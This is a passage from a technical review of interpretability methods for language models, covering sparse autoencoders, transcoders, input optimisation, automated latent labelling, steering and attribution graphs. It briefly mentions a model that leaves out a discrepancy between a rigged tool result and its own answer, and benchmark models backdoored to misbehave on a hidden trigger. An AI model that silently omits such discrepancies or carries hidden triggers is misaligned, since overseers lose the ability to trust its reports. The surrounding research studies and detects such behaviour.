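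Some latents without a counterpart were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

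Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most latents returned either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were also less interesting to explain, since 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents.

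Unstable latents from different runs covered much the same part of the activation space, even though their individual directions differed. The network that learned a map of American cities illustrates how this can happen. A position on a map can be given as distances north and east, or equally well as distances north-east and south-east. Two autoencoders might learn different pairs of axes and reconstruct the positions equally well. The map would then be a real part of the network's representation, but neither pair of axes would be the correct one.

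This defence works better for the dictionary as a whole than for a single latent. A researcher who wants to explain one latent needs to know whether it would still appear if the autoencoder were trained with a different random seed. They can train more autoencoders and explain only the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from recurring latents and found no loss in reconstruction, but this requires training several autoencoders first.

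The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference with 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the latents had a close match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Automatic descriptions did not consistently improve with more data, and sometimes scored higher with less. So neither accurate reconstruction nor a good description shows that a latent is reproducible.

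Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an autoencoder trained on a random fraction of the data will learn the same latents as one trained on all of it. The main conditions are that the loss has a single best set of latents and that training finds it. Autoencoders trained on identical data with different random seeds learned different latents, which suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

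### Latents that change with dictionary size

The researcher chooses how many latents a dictionary has, and this affects what each latent means. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to strings that decode to ordinary text, a distinction the team had not thought to look for. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

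Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary summarises a larger, ideal set of features, much as "base64" summarises its three subtypes. On this view, the dictionary's size sets the level of detail and does not make the latents arbitrary. But the team also found that a larger dictionary doesn't always just add detail, since latents can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues (2025) argued from similar evidence that latents are not canonical units of analysis.

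The sparsity penalty can also distort a general concept. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the model represents these two properties as directions p and q, at right angles and of length 1, so that "lion" produces p + q. Using one latent for each property incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "lion" latent that points along p + q needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore reduce the penalty by leaving the "starts with L" latent inactive on "lion", which researchers call absorption. Someone studying the general latent would find puzzling exceptions that come from the autoencoder, not the model.

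There may also be no single right level of detail. Suppose a model stores 1,000 animals as different combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. A dictionary could have a latent for each attribute, with many active for every animal. A larger dictionary could have a latent for each animal, and only one would need to be active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary. But if part of the model compares the sizes of animals, the smaller one describes that computation better. Different parts of a model may use the same activations in different ways.

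### What the dictionary leaves out

No practical sparse autoencoder reconstructs its layer perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations in the one-layer model with their main dictionary's reconstructions, the model's loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had removed the feed-forward block's contribution altogether. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

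Part of the remainder is probably concepts that are too rare to have a latent in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally must be to have a latent for it. Someone who finds no latent for a rare but important concept could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

A larger dictionary and a weaker penalty recover more. In the one-layer model, 131,072 latents reduced the 21% to 5.5%. But large dictionaries take a lot of compute to train, and many of their latents can go unused. Of the 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% were inactive throughout a test on 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest of the three dictionaries.

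In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from learning latents to finding the interesting ones. Working with 36,864 latents from one layer of a small model, they built a program that groups latents with similar descriptions so that people can browse them.

### Readable latents in random networks

A readable latent might reflect the input text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained plausible automatic descriptions of the latents. This can happen because even a random network receives a different embedding for each token. A latent that is active only on the word "nature" may therefore just identify the input word.

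Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens such as "file" and "nature". Others responded to odd subsets of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for these. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

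The two results are compatible, since a random network can produce latents with plausible labels while a trained one produces latents for more complex concepts. A plausible label alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the concept. An intervention provides better evidence, because if changing a latent changes the model's output in the way its label predicts, the label describes something about the model and not just the data.

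### When simpler methods do as well

Some tasks don't require a dictionary. Arora and colleagues, for example, built verb-agreement circuits from neurons. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find the latent for churches in an image classifier, then edited the network's weights to suppress it. Accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, while other classes were hardly affected. ROME, an existing editing method that needs only an example image and no autoencoder, had much the same effect.

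Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons start with a concept the researcher already knows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues whose title states this position: *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. If a researcher has labelled examples of churches, a method that learns from the labels has an advantage over one that does not use them. But nobody would have had labels for a concept they did not know to look for, such as base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

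The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the case for sparse autoencoders to generating hypotheses. A researcher who has already settled on a concept may do better with another method.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the model computes them. A transcoder imitates the computation. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it receives the vector x that enters a feed-forward block and learns to predict the vector y that comes out. Its training objective is

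‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖,

where ŷ is the decoder's prediction. The units are again latents, each with a condition that activates it and a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream.

This makes connections between layers easier to trace. If latent i in an early transcoder has activation f_i and output direction d_i, and latent j in a later one has encoder vector e_j, then latent i directly contributes

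f_i (d_i · e_j)

to latent j before the ReLU, at the same token position and ignoring normalisation. With f_i = 3 and d_i · e_j = 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. The factor d_i · e_j is the same for every input. If a researcher instead places sparse autoencoders before and after an ordinary feed-forward block, the effect of one latent on another passes through all the block's neurons and can change from one input to the next.

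In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe a version that spans several layers. In their example, latents for Michael Jordan and for sport together activate a latent for discussions of basketball.

The drawback of transcoders is that the researcher studies a substitute for the model. A transcoder can predict a block's output accurately on ordinary text while computing it in a different way, and any errors carry over into later layers. Tracing a whole model also requires transcoders for all its feed-forward blocks. Transcoders learn their latents in much the same way as sparse autoencoders, so their latents probably also depend on dictionary size and random seeds.

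### Directions from labelled examples

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can find a direction for it without training a dictionary. The simplest method is to average the activations on inputs that contain the concept, average those on inputs that don't, and subtract:

d = μ₊ − μ₋.

In the earlier four-neuron code, the chimpanzee is (1, 1, 1, 0), the gorilla (1, 1, 0, 0), the onion (1, 0, 0, 1) and the bicycle (0, 1, 1, 1). The average for the two apes is (1, 1, 0.5, 0) and the average for the other two is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0, −1). The activation along this direction is 1 for both apes and −0.5 for both the onion and the bicycle, so it separates the two groups even though no single neuron stands for apes.

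A direction found by a linear probe can also replace the neuron as the unit to explain. Bäuerle and Wexler, for example, used a linear classifier to find their direction for "he" and "she". TCAV, a method for image classifiers, measures how sensitive the network's output is to the direction for a user-defined concept.

These methods take little compute and give the unit a meaning from the start, but they need labelled examples and, as Flovik points out for TCAV, can find only concepts that someone has thought of. The label can also be wrong. In the example, the largest weight is on neuron 4, which is active for the onion and the bicycle, so the direction could equally mean "ape" or "not an onion or a bicycle". Finding out which would require further examples, such as a dog. As Sawant and Krejčí note, a successful probe shows that the information is present but not how the model uses it.

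Here the researcher already has a label for the direction and can use feature visualisation to check it. If the optimised input for the "ape" direction contained no apes, that would be a reason to doubt the label.

### Models trained for readable neurons

The last option is to keep the neuron as the unit and change the model. Softmax linear units, or SoLU, are a replacement for ReLU that discourages a layer from spreading a feature over many neurons. The function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight:

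SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x).

For the inputs (3, 0, 0), the softmax weight of the first neuron is 0.87, so its output is 2.61, close to its input of 3. For (1, 1, 1), each weight is one third, and so is each output. A feature concentrated in one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread evenly over three neurons loses two thirds. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found neurons in one-layer SoLU models for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals. Their sparse autoencoder later found latents for the same three things in an ordinary model, which is some evidence that neither method created these features.

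Making activations sparse does not guarantee interpretable neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. They conclude that changes to the architecture cannot make a language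 model's neurons fully monosemantic.

Their argument concerns sparse activations. Weight-sparse transformers, a design from 2025, make the connections sparse instead. Training sets most of the weights to zero, so each neuron has few inputs and outputs, which makes them easier to trace. The toy argument still applies to some extent, because a neuron with few connections can also lower the loss by representing two features.

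Both designs require training a new model, and their constraints limit how well a model of a given size can predict text. A researcher who wants to understand an existing model such as Claude 3 Sonnet can't use either design, because readable neurons in a specially trained model don't show what another model's neurons detect.

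## Does it work when the target is a latent instead of a neuron?

A search over tokens can find text that activates most latents, often more strongly than the best real text does, and people can recognise many latents' themes in the results. Most of the evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and none of the studies below ran the same search on neurons. In the largest test so far, generated texts also led to worse descriptions of what a latent responds to than real texts did.

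Latents could be easier or harder targets than neurons. Thompson and colleagues hoped that EPO's texts would be easier to interpret for latents, which are supposed to have fewer meanings. But if only one word in the vocabulary activates a latent, Cardoso and colleagues compare finding that word to looking for a needle in a haystack.

Researchers first applied EPO to latents in 2024, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. Most of the texts EPO generated had the same themes as the latents' dataset examples. For a latent that responds to text about legalisation, the first run found a mostly readable text with a higher activation than any example from 3 million tokens. Cardoso and colleagues describe the texts from this work as moderately interpretable. The experiments showed that EPO could work on latents, but didn't establish how often it does.

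### A benchmark of 205 latents

Graham and colleagues built a benchmark called ContextBench to compare methods on many kinds of latent. They chose 205 latents by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and sorted them in three ways:

- Density is the share of tokens on which the latent is active.
- Vocabulary diversity is the range of words that activate it. A latent for the word "off" would be low on this scale, and one for German text would be high.
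- Locality describes whether the latent responds to a single token or to a whole passage.

Each scale has three levels, which gives 27 combinations, and the benchmark has at least two latents for each. The team left out very common and very rare latents and looked for interesting ones, so the results don't show how well a method would do on a whole dictionary.

EPO can get stuck when two tokens have to change together. The team therefore developed two versions that make larger changes:

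- EPO-Assist shows the current texts, ranked by activation, to the language model GPT-4o every 50 iterations and asks for new ones. GPT-4o does not see the latent's label.
- EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in missing words. Every 15 iterations it keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random quarter of the rest, and LLaDA rewrites everything else.

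They compared these with three alternatives. The first was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient-guided search that EPO extends, which has no fluency term. The second was GPT-4o on its own, which wrote new texts from the latent's label and top dataset examples. The third was the dataset examples themselves. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The table shows how often each method produced the higher activation.

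| Method | Beat the best dataset example | Beat GPT-4o | Beat plain EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.3% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 98.7% | 57.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% | 60.0% |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% | 6.3% |

All three versions of EPO almost always beat real text. The two new versions improved on plain EPO only slightly, and EPO-Assist may not have improved on it, since its 95% confidence interval is 47% to 66%. The percentages also seem to cover only half of the benchmark, because the appendix repeats the table with one small difference and states that its results are for 102 Gemma latents.

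The fluency limits affect these results too. The team chose them to match the range of human-written text, but the limits excluded about a fifth of the dataset examples, which may have made real text look weaker than it is. Cross-entropy does seem to measure how natural a text sounds, though. Five people rated 80 texts from another of the benchmark's tasks, and their ratings closely followed it (a rank correlation of 0.94).

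On average, EPO's texts activated a latent 3.1 times as strongly as the maximum recorded for it in a training corpus. This figure is less reliable than the percentages in the table. By definition, no dataset example should exceed 1 on this scale, but one scored 35, so the two measurements must have been made differently. This doesn't affect the percentages, because they compare texts for the same latent, and dividing both activations by the same number doesn't change which is higher.

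The variety of words that activated a latent mattered most. The greater the variety, the further EPO's two new versions exceeded the dataset maximum. The results also depended on whether the methods maximised a latent's peak activation or its average over the whole text. With the average, plain EPO beat the best dataset example on 67% of latents, while EPO-Inpainting did so on only 50%.

The benchmark also includes models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears, and EPO rarely recovered the trigger.

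### When the label is wrong

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, publishes dataset examples and automatically written labels. The label for one latent in the benchmark was misleading, because the latent was mostly active on the number "1". GPT-4o was given the label, and its texts did not activate the latent strongly. The EPO methods relied only on the latent's activation and found texts that activated it strongly. A researcher could have used those texts to correct the label.

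The top dataset examples for another latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities. The optimised texts activated it more strongly and mentioned famous people from the past. The emphasis on recent names probably came from the dataset rather than the latent.

These cases show an advantage of constructing an input, but Graham and colleagues picked them as illustrations and don't report how often optimised text corrected a label. Real text might also have exposed the first mistake, because the number "1" is common and a sample from the latent's whole range of activations would probably have included it many times.

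### Why searches get stuck

The same search can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text on 50 latents, most of them difficult. The gap between the best and worst runs was typically a fifth of the highest dataset activation. Starting from text written by a language model led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

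They designed their own method, ADAPT, to make such failures less common. It has three main features:

1. It begins with a beam search, which needs no gradients. Starting from single tokens, it repeatedly adds words that the model considers likely and keeps the most activating texts. It also inserts words in the middle. ADAPT measures the activation at the last token, so a search that could only add to the end might respond to a latent for "foo" by writing "foo foo foo" and never improve the earlier context.
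2. It mixes two ways of changing a token. About half the steps use the gradient to find replacements, and the rest draw them from the model's own predictions. The gradient tends to underrate some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, and the second method can still find them.
3. It develops three groups of texts separately. Each group always keeps its best texts, so an early success in one can't crowd out the others. If all three arrive at the same theme, this is also better evidence than several texts descended from one ancestor, as in EPO.

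The team tested ADAPT on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, using texts of about ten tokens. They chose the latents from the first 1,000 in each layer and balanced them by density, diversity and locality. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents and than beam search alone on 84.0%. Of the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and beam search in the last ones. Combining them gave more even results across the model.

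### Two rankings of the same methods

Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents, but Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. One reason for the difference is that Graham's team counted only fluent texts, while Cardoso's compared raw activations.

For example, suppose GCG finds gibberish with an activation of 20 and a cross-entropy of 12, while EPO finds a text with an activation of 15 and a cross-entropy of 7. The gibberish has the higher activation, but a cross-entropy limit of 9 excludes it. EPO's text is then compared only with any text GCG has found that falls within the limit.

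The teams also ran the methods differently. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on six texts independently and took the best one. Their version of EPO also used six texts, but spread them across different fluency weights, and the texts tended to become variations of one another. In the other study, GCG used only one text per run. Even without the fluency limits, GCG's texts in that study averaged 2.2 times the dataset maximum activation, against 3.3 for EPO's. Those averages have the measurement problem described above, but they suggest that the limits don't fully explain the reversal.

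Neither ranking therefore shows that one method is better in general. The first comparison is more relevant to a researcher who wants a text that could occur in practice, and the second to one who wants to know how strongly any token sequence can activate a latent.

### Does the text have to be fluent?

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent texts are more likely to occur in real use and reveal more about how the model works. Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency matters for this purpose. They tested whether a fluency penalty helps the search avoid dead ends and whether it makes the result easier to interpret.

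For the first test, they ran GCG on the 50 difficult latents with a penalty added at four strengths. Stronger penalties led to lower activations, so the penalty hindered the search.

For the second, three raters, one of them an author of the study, judged texts for 60 latents, made up of the 50 difficult ones and ten more for which a search had exceeded the dataset maximum. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation written by the team, the top dataset examples, and three texts in random order from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT. They rated the texts from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). Agreement between the raters was 0.650 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

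The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than GCG's. The ratings of GCG's texts were correlated with their activations (0.645). GCG usually produces gibberish, but almost all of its texts whose activations exceeded the dataset maximum were interpretable.

This is good evidence that a text doesn't have to read well to contain a recognisable pattern. But the raters already knew what each latent responded to. Someone who doesn't know that a latent responds to magnets may not be able to tell that "magnetism" is the token that matters in a jumble of others. The scale partly accounted for this, since a text scored only 3 if its pattern made sense in context but wasn't evident from the text alone. A stricter test would show people only the optimised texts and ask them to predict which new texts activate the latent, as in the experiments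 on image classifiers.

In the experiment, adding one particular fluency penalty to GCG didn't help, but fluency may still be useful when a method introduces it differently. ADAPT starts with words to which the model assigns high probability, takes many of its replacements from the model's predictions, and applies a fluency penalty that grows during the search. Any of these could have made its texts easier to interpret.

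Activation accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the ratings (the correlation of 0.645, squared), so a high activation is a useful sign that a text will be interpretable but can't replace asking people.

### Two latents at once

A search can also look for a text that activates two latents together. Maximising the sum of their activations, a and b, would allow the search to ignore one of them. Cardoso and colleagues instead used a formula from the 2024 experiments:

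(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10.

The table shows how it rewards a balance between the two.

| a | b | Sum | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 3,263 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5,120 |

The team combined a latent for Marvel films with one for magnets. ADAPT found a text containing "Stark magnet", which fits both because Tony Stark is a character in the films. A dataset search would need a real passage about both subjects, and such passages could be very rare.

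Some pairs of latents are impossible to combine. If each responds to a different word, no single token can strongly activate both. In the pairs that worked, at least one latent responded to the wider context. The team shows three successful examples but gives no success rate.

### A trained generator

All these methods run a new search for every latent. In the benchmark, EPO took about one second per iteration on Gemma 2 2B. The team used three runs of 150 iterations for each latent, which took about eight minutes. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take one GPU three months. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per latent, or 15 days for the same dictionary.

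De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a generator that avoids the separate searches. It is a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B that takes a direction as input and writes text meant to activate that direction. They first trained it on directions paired with texts that activate them, then used reinforcement learning to reward it when the original model's activations on its text pointed along the given direction. Once trained, it writes 64 texts in about three seconds.

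For a latent, the input is its encoder vector e. The latent's activation at a token with residual stream h depends on e · h = ‖e‖ ‖h‖ cos(e, h), so text that brings h closer to the direction of e generally raises the activation.

The team tested the generator on 512 latents held out from its training, taken from a dictionary of about 131,000. They counted a latent as activated if it exceeded the sparse autoencoder's own threshold. The best of eight generated texts activated the latent 89% of the time and beat the best example from 10 million tokens of real text 31% of the time. With 64 texts, these figures rose to 94% and 46%. The success rates against real text are lower than EPO's in the benchmark, but the models, datasets and rules for counting texts were all different. The team did not run EPO or GCG on these 512 latents, so it is unclear whether a separate search would have done better.

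Most failures involved rare latents. Among the rarest quarter of latents, the best of eight texts activated its target 62% of the time, compared with at least 97% in the other three quarters. The generator also often failed on latents that depend on a text's structure. It failed on 29% of latents for lists and tables, but on almost none of the latents for topics.

Text that activates these latents does exist. A language model shown 16 dataset examples instead of the direction succeeded on 85% of the rarest quarter. The team suggests that the direction alone doesn't convey enough about the context in which such a latent is active. Further training on the failures made the generator worse. In one attempt, it learned to activate 26 more latents but could no longer activate 304 others.

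Success also depends on the dictionary. For latents from a dictionary of 2 million, the best of eight texts succeeded less than half the time on average. The team thinks this may be because latents in a larger dictionary have narrower meanings.

### High activation and a poor description

Latent 68830 in the smaller dictionary shows how a strongly activating text can mislead. The table gives excerpts from four texts and the latent's highest activation in each.

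| Source | Text | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The analysis resulted in identification numerous known | 16.98 |
| Generator | The analysis uncovered numerous known compounds | 15.88 |
| Real text | genes for 81 diseases, including various forms of epilepsy | 15.71 |
| Real text | as well as detecting many new variants | 13.16 |

The generated texts activate the latent more strongly than the real examples do, and they share a clearer theme. A researcher would probably conclude from them that the latent responds to analyses that identify many known compounds. The real examples suggest that it responds to something broader, such as reports of scientific findings.

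De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested both interpretations. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 sixteen texts, either all generated or all real, and asked it to describe the latent. The same model then used the description to decide which of 40 new passages activated the latent. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 50%. The description based on generated texts scored 62%, and the one based on real texts scored 88%. The generated texts activated the latent more strongly, but they covered only a small part of what it responds to.

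Generated texts can also give a better description than real text, as they did for latent 39321, which the team chose as a best case. This latent responds to "perpetuate" and related words. The real examples were about conflict, stereotypes and similar problems, and the description based on them mentioned negative conditions. The generated texts were about earthquakes and future generations, and the description based on them also included "propagate". The description from generated texts scored 88%, compared with 72% for the one from real text.

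Across all the latents Claude described, its descriptions averaged 68% when based on generated texts and 81% when based on real texts. The descriptions from generated texts were too narrow. With them, Claude recognised only 38% of the passages that activated a latent, compared with 71% with descriptions from real texts, although it also raised fewer false alarms. This may be because training rewards the generator for a strong match but not for variety. Choosing the 16 most varied of the 64 generated texts raised the average to only 69%.

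The test somewhat favours real text because the new passages are also real, just as the photograph tests favoured photographs. The generated examples were also about half as long as the real ones. Neither point changes the result for latent 68830, where someone relying on the strongest inputs would have missed much of the ordinary text that activates it.

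## What is used in place of synthetic inputs?

Researchers who want to know what a latent represents usually start with real text. A program finds passages that activate the latent, and a language model describes what they have in common. Researchers also study a unit's effect on the model's output, trace how units activate one another, or train a language model to describe a whole activation vector. None of these methods requires a search over tokens. Their results are usually easier to read than optimised text, but the descriptions can still be wrong.

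### Real text labelled by a language model

Researchers label latents much as Bills and colleagues labelled neurons, but with simpler scoring. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labels latents in Llama 3.2 1B as follows:

1. Run a collection of text through the model and record the latent's activations.
2. Take the 40 highest, each with 32 tokens of surrounding text, and have GPT-4.1 describe what the latent responds to.
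3. Pick 100 examples for scoring. Half come from all parts of the latent's activation range, and the latent is inactive on the other half.
4. Give a language model the description and ask which examples activate the latent.

Researchers call this test detection. EleutherAI points out that judging a whole passage is easier than predicting an activation for every token, so smaller and faster models can do it. In another test, fuzzing, a model sees examples with a few words highlighted and judges whether the latent is active on those words. This can reveal that a description fits the right sentences but the wrong words.

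*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the usual score as

(1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m],

where M is the number of passages kept aside for scoring, y_m records whether the latent is active in passage m, and ŷ_m is the language model's answer. The score is simply the share of correct answers.

A label's accuracy depends heavily on the mix of test passages. Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that is active on 5% of inputs and a concept that occurs in 0.1% of them. The neuron is active on 90% of the inputs that contain the concept, but only 1.8% of the inputs that activate it contain the concept. If the neuron were labelled with that concept, the label would correctly predict whether the neuron is active on 95% of a random sample, because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept usually absent. If half of the test passages activated the neuron, the label would be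 right on only about 51% of them.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to describe 20,000 latents from each of three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. About three quarters of the descriptions scored above 80% on detection. The work cost roughly $1,000, or about two cents per latent. The latents in Llama cost about nine cents each, nearly all of it for scoring.

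The typical error is a label that fits the examples but not the latent. Marcílio-Jr and Eler had GPT-5 mini describe each latent from its top 16 contexts. One label covers file extensions such as "yml", abbreviations, and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", which looks more like a list of the examples than a description of what they share. Another describes tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The prompt put these brackets around every activating token, so GPT-5 mini was probably describing the prompt.

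*DLM-Scope* (2026) has a language model label each latent from passages that activate it strongly. It then scores the label using extra passages, some that activate the latent more weakly and some random ones on which it is inactive. The extra passages can lower a bad label's score, but they don't improve the label. Including weaker activations when writing the label should make it less narrow.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, let the labelling model propose several competing descriptions, test them on prompts designed for the purpose, and revise them. This gave better descriptions than labelling in one pass, both for latents in Gemma 2 models and for neurons in weight-sparse transformers. The method also depends less on the dataset, because the prompts don't have to come from it.

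*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that a score based on a written description also depends on the prompts and settings used to produce the description, so a low score may be due to those rather than the latent. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), Boggust, Ren and colleagues replaced free prose with a structured language for describing patterns. Their descriptions were as accurate as prose descriptions, but shorter and more consistent.

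### Reading a unit by its effect

A description of what activates a unit may not reveal what the unit does. For example, a neuron for "words ending in 'un'" helps Llama answer "Austin". Researchers can examine the vector d that a unit adds to the residual stream to find out what the unit does.

The simplest method projects d onto the vocabulary. At the end of the model, the score for each possible next token w is the dot product of the residual stream with an output vector u_w. Ignoring normalisation and the layers in between, a latent with activation f therefore changes the score for w by

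f (d · u_w).

The researcher computes d · u_w for every token and reads the tokens with the highest values. If the values are 0.4 for "Paris", 0.3 for "London" and −0.2 for "the", an activation of 5 raises the score of "Paris" by 2 and "London" by 1.5, and lowers the score of "the" by 1. The latent seems to promote capital cities.

This requires one matrix multiplication and no text, but it captures only the direct effect. A latent in an early layer may work mostly through later layers, in which case the list can look meaningless even if the latent matters.

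Steering includes these indirect effects. The researcher adds a multiple of d to the residual stream while the model generates text, then compares the text with the model's normal output. Karvonen and colleagues tested a method by Minder and colleagues that combines steering with one of the verbal methods described below. The vectors were differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. An auditing agent given the results scored 2 out of 5 on average, where a 2 meant identifying the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The agent may have been unable to score higher because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

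The main difficulty with steering is choosing its strength. Weak steering may reveal nothing, while strong steering can produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. Minder and colleagues' method needed about 100 trial runs to set the strength, and worked best when the model was close to incoherent. Some vectors don't work at all. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made steering vectors for several dozen concepts and had to drop "xylophones" because its vector did not make the model talk about xylophones.

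A description can combine evidence from a latent's inputs and outputs. Suppose a latent is active on the names of countries and makes the names of capitals more likely. The first fact alone suggests that the latent simply detects countries, and the second alone suggests that it simply promotes capitals, but together they suggest that it helps the model recall a country's capital. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested how well descriptions predicted both a latent's activations and its effects. Combining the two kinds of evidence consistently gave the best results.

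Researchers can also check a latent's label by changing the latent and observing the effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced intervention scoring, which judges whether those effects are interpretable. The method accounted for some latents that tests based on activating text had missed.

### Tracing how units act on one another

An attribution graph shows which units led a model to a particular output on a particular prompt. Anthropic's researchers developed the method in 2025. In outline, it works like this:

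1. Replace the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, so that their output is a sum of latents.
2. Run one prompt and record which latents are active. Keep the attention weights from this run fixed.
3. Calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later one and to the output. Between two latents at the same position, this is the product f_i (d_i · e_j) from the earlier section on transcoders.
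4. Remove the weak connections, label the remaining latents and group those with similar labels.
5. Suppress a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a graph of sparse-autoencoder latents to investigate a misreported tool result. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a code tool they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

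The graph contained a latent for "ends in 91" that was already active while Claude read the question. It outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. Claude had apparently worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. Feature visualisation could at best have shown that one latent responds to numbers ending in 91, not where the answer came from.

A graph includes only active latents, so it can leave out something important. Suppose one latent contributes 1 to a later latent and another contributes −1.5. The total is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the later latent doesn't appear in the graph. Without the negative contribution, its activation would be 1. The graph also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

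The graph also inherits the faults of its latents, including wrong labels and any activity the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Interpreting it takes skill, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

### Describing an activation in words

The remaining methods use a language model to translate an activation vector into prose. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the main early versions. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, take the activation at one token and insert it into a second run with another prompt, such as "The name of the city is", which the model then continues. No training is needed if both runs use the same model.

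LatentQA, also from 2024, trains a model to describe activations. The training data contains conversations in which an assistant has a hidden instruction to behave in a certain way, for example like a pirate. The describing model receives activations from these conversations and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

Karvonen and colleagues trained on a wider range of tasks and called the result an activation oracle. Besides questions about instructions, their million examples included yes-or-no questions about a text and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the given activations. A question to the oracle contains one placeholder token for each activation vector v. Early in the oracle's own processing, the program changes the vector h at that position to

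h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

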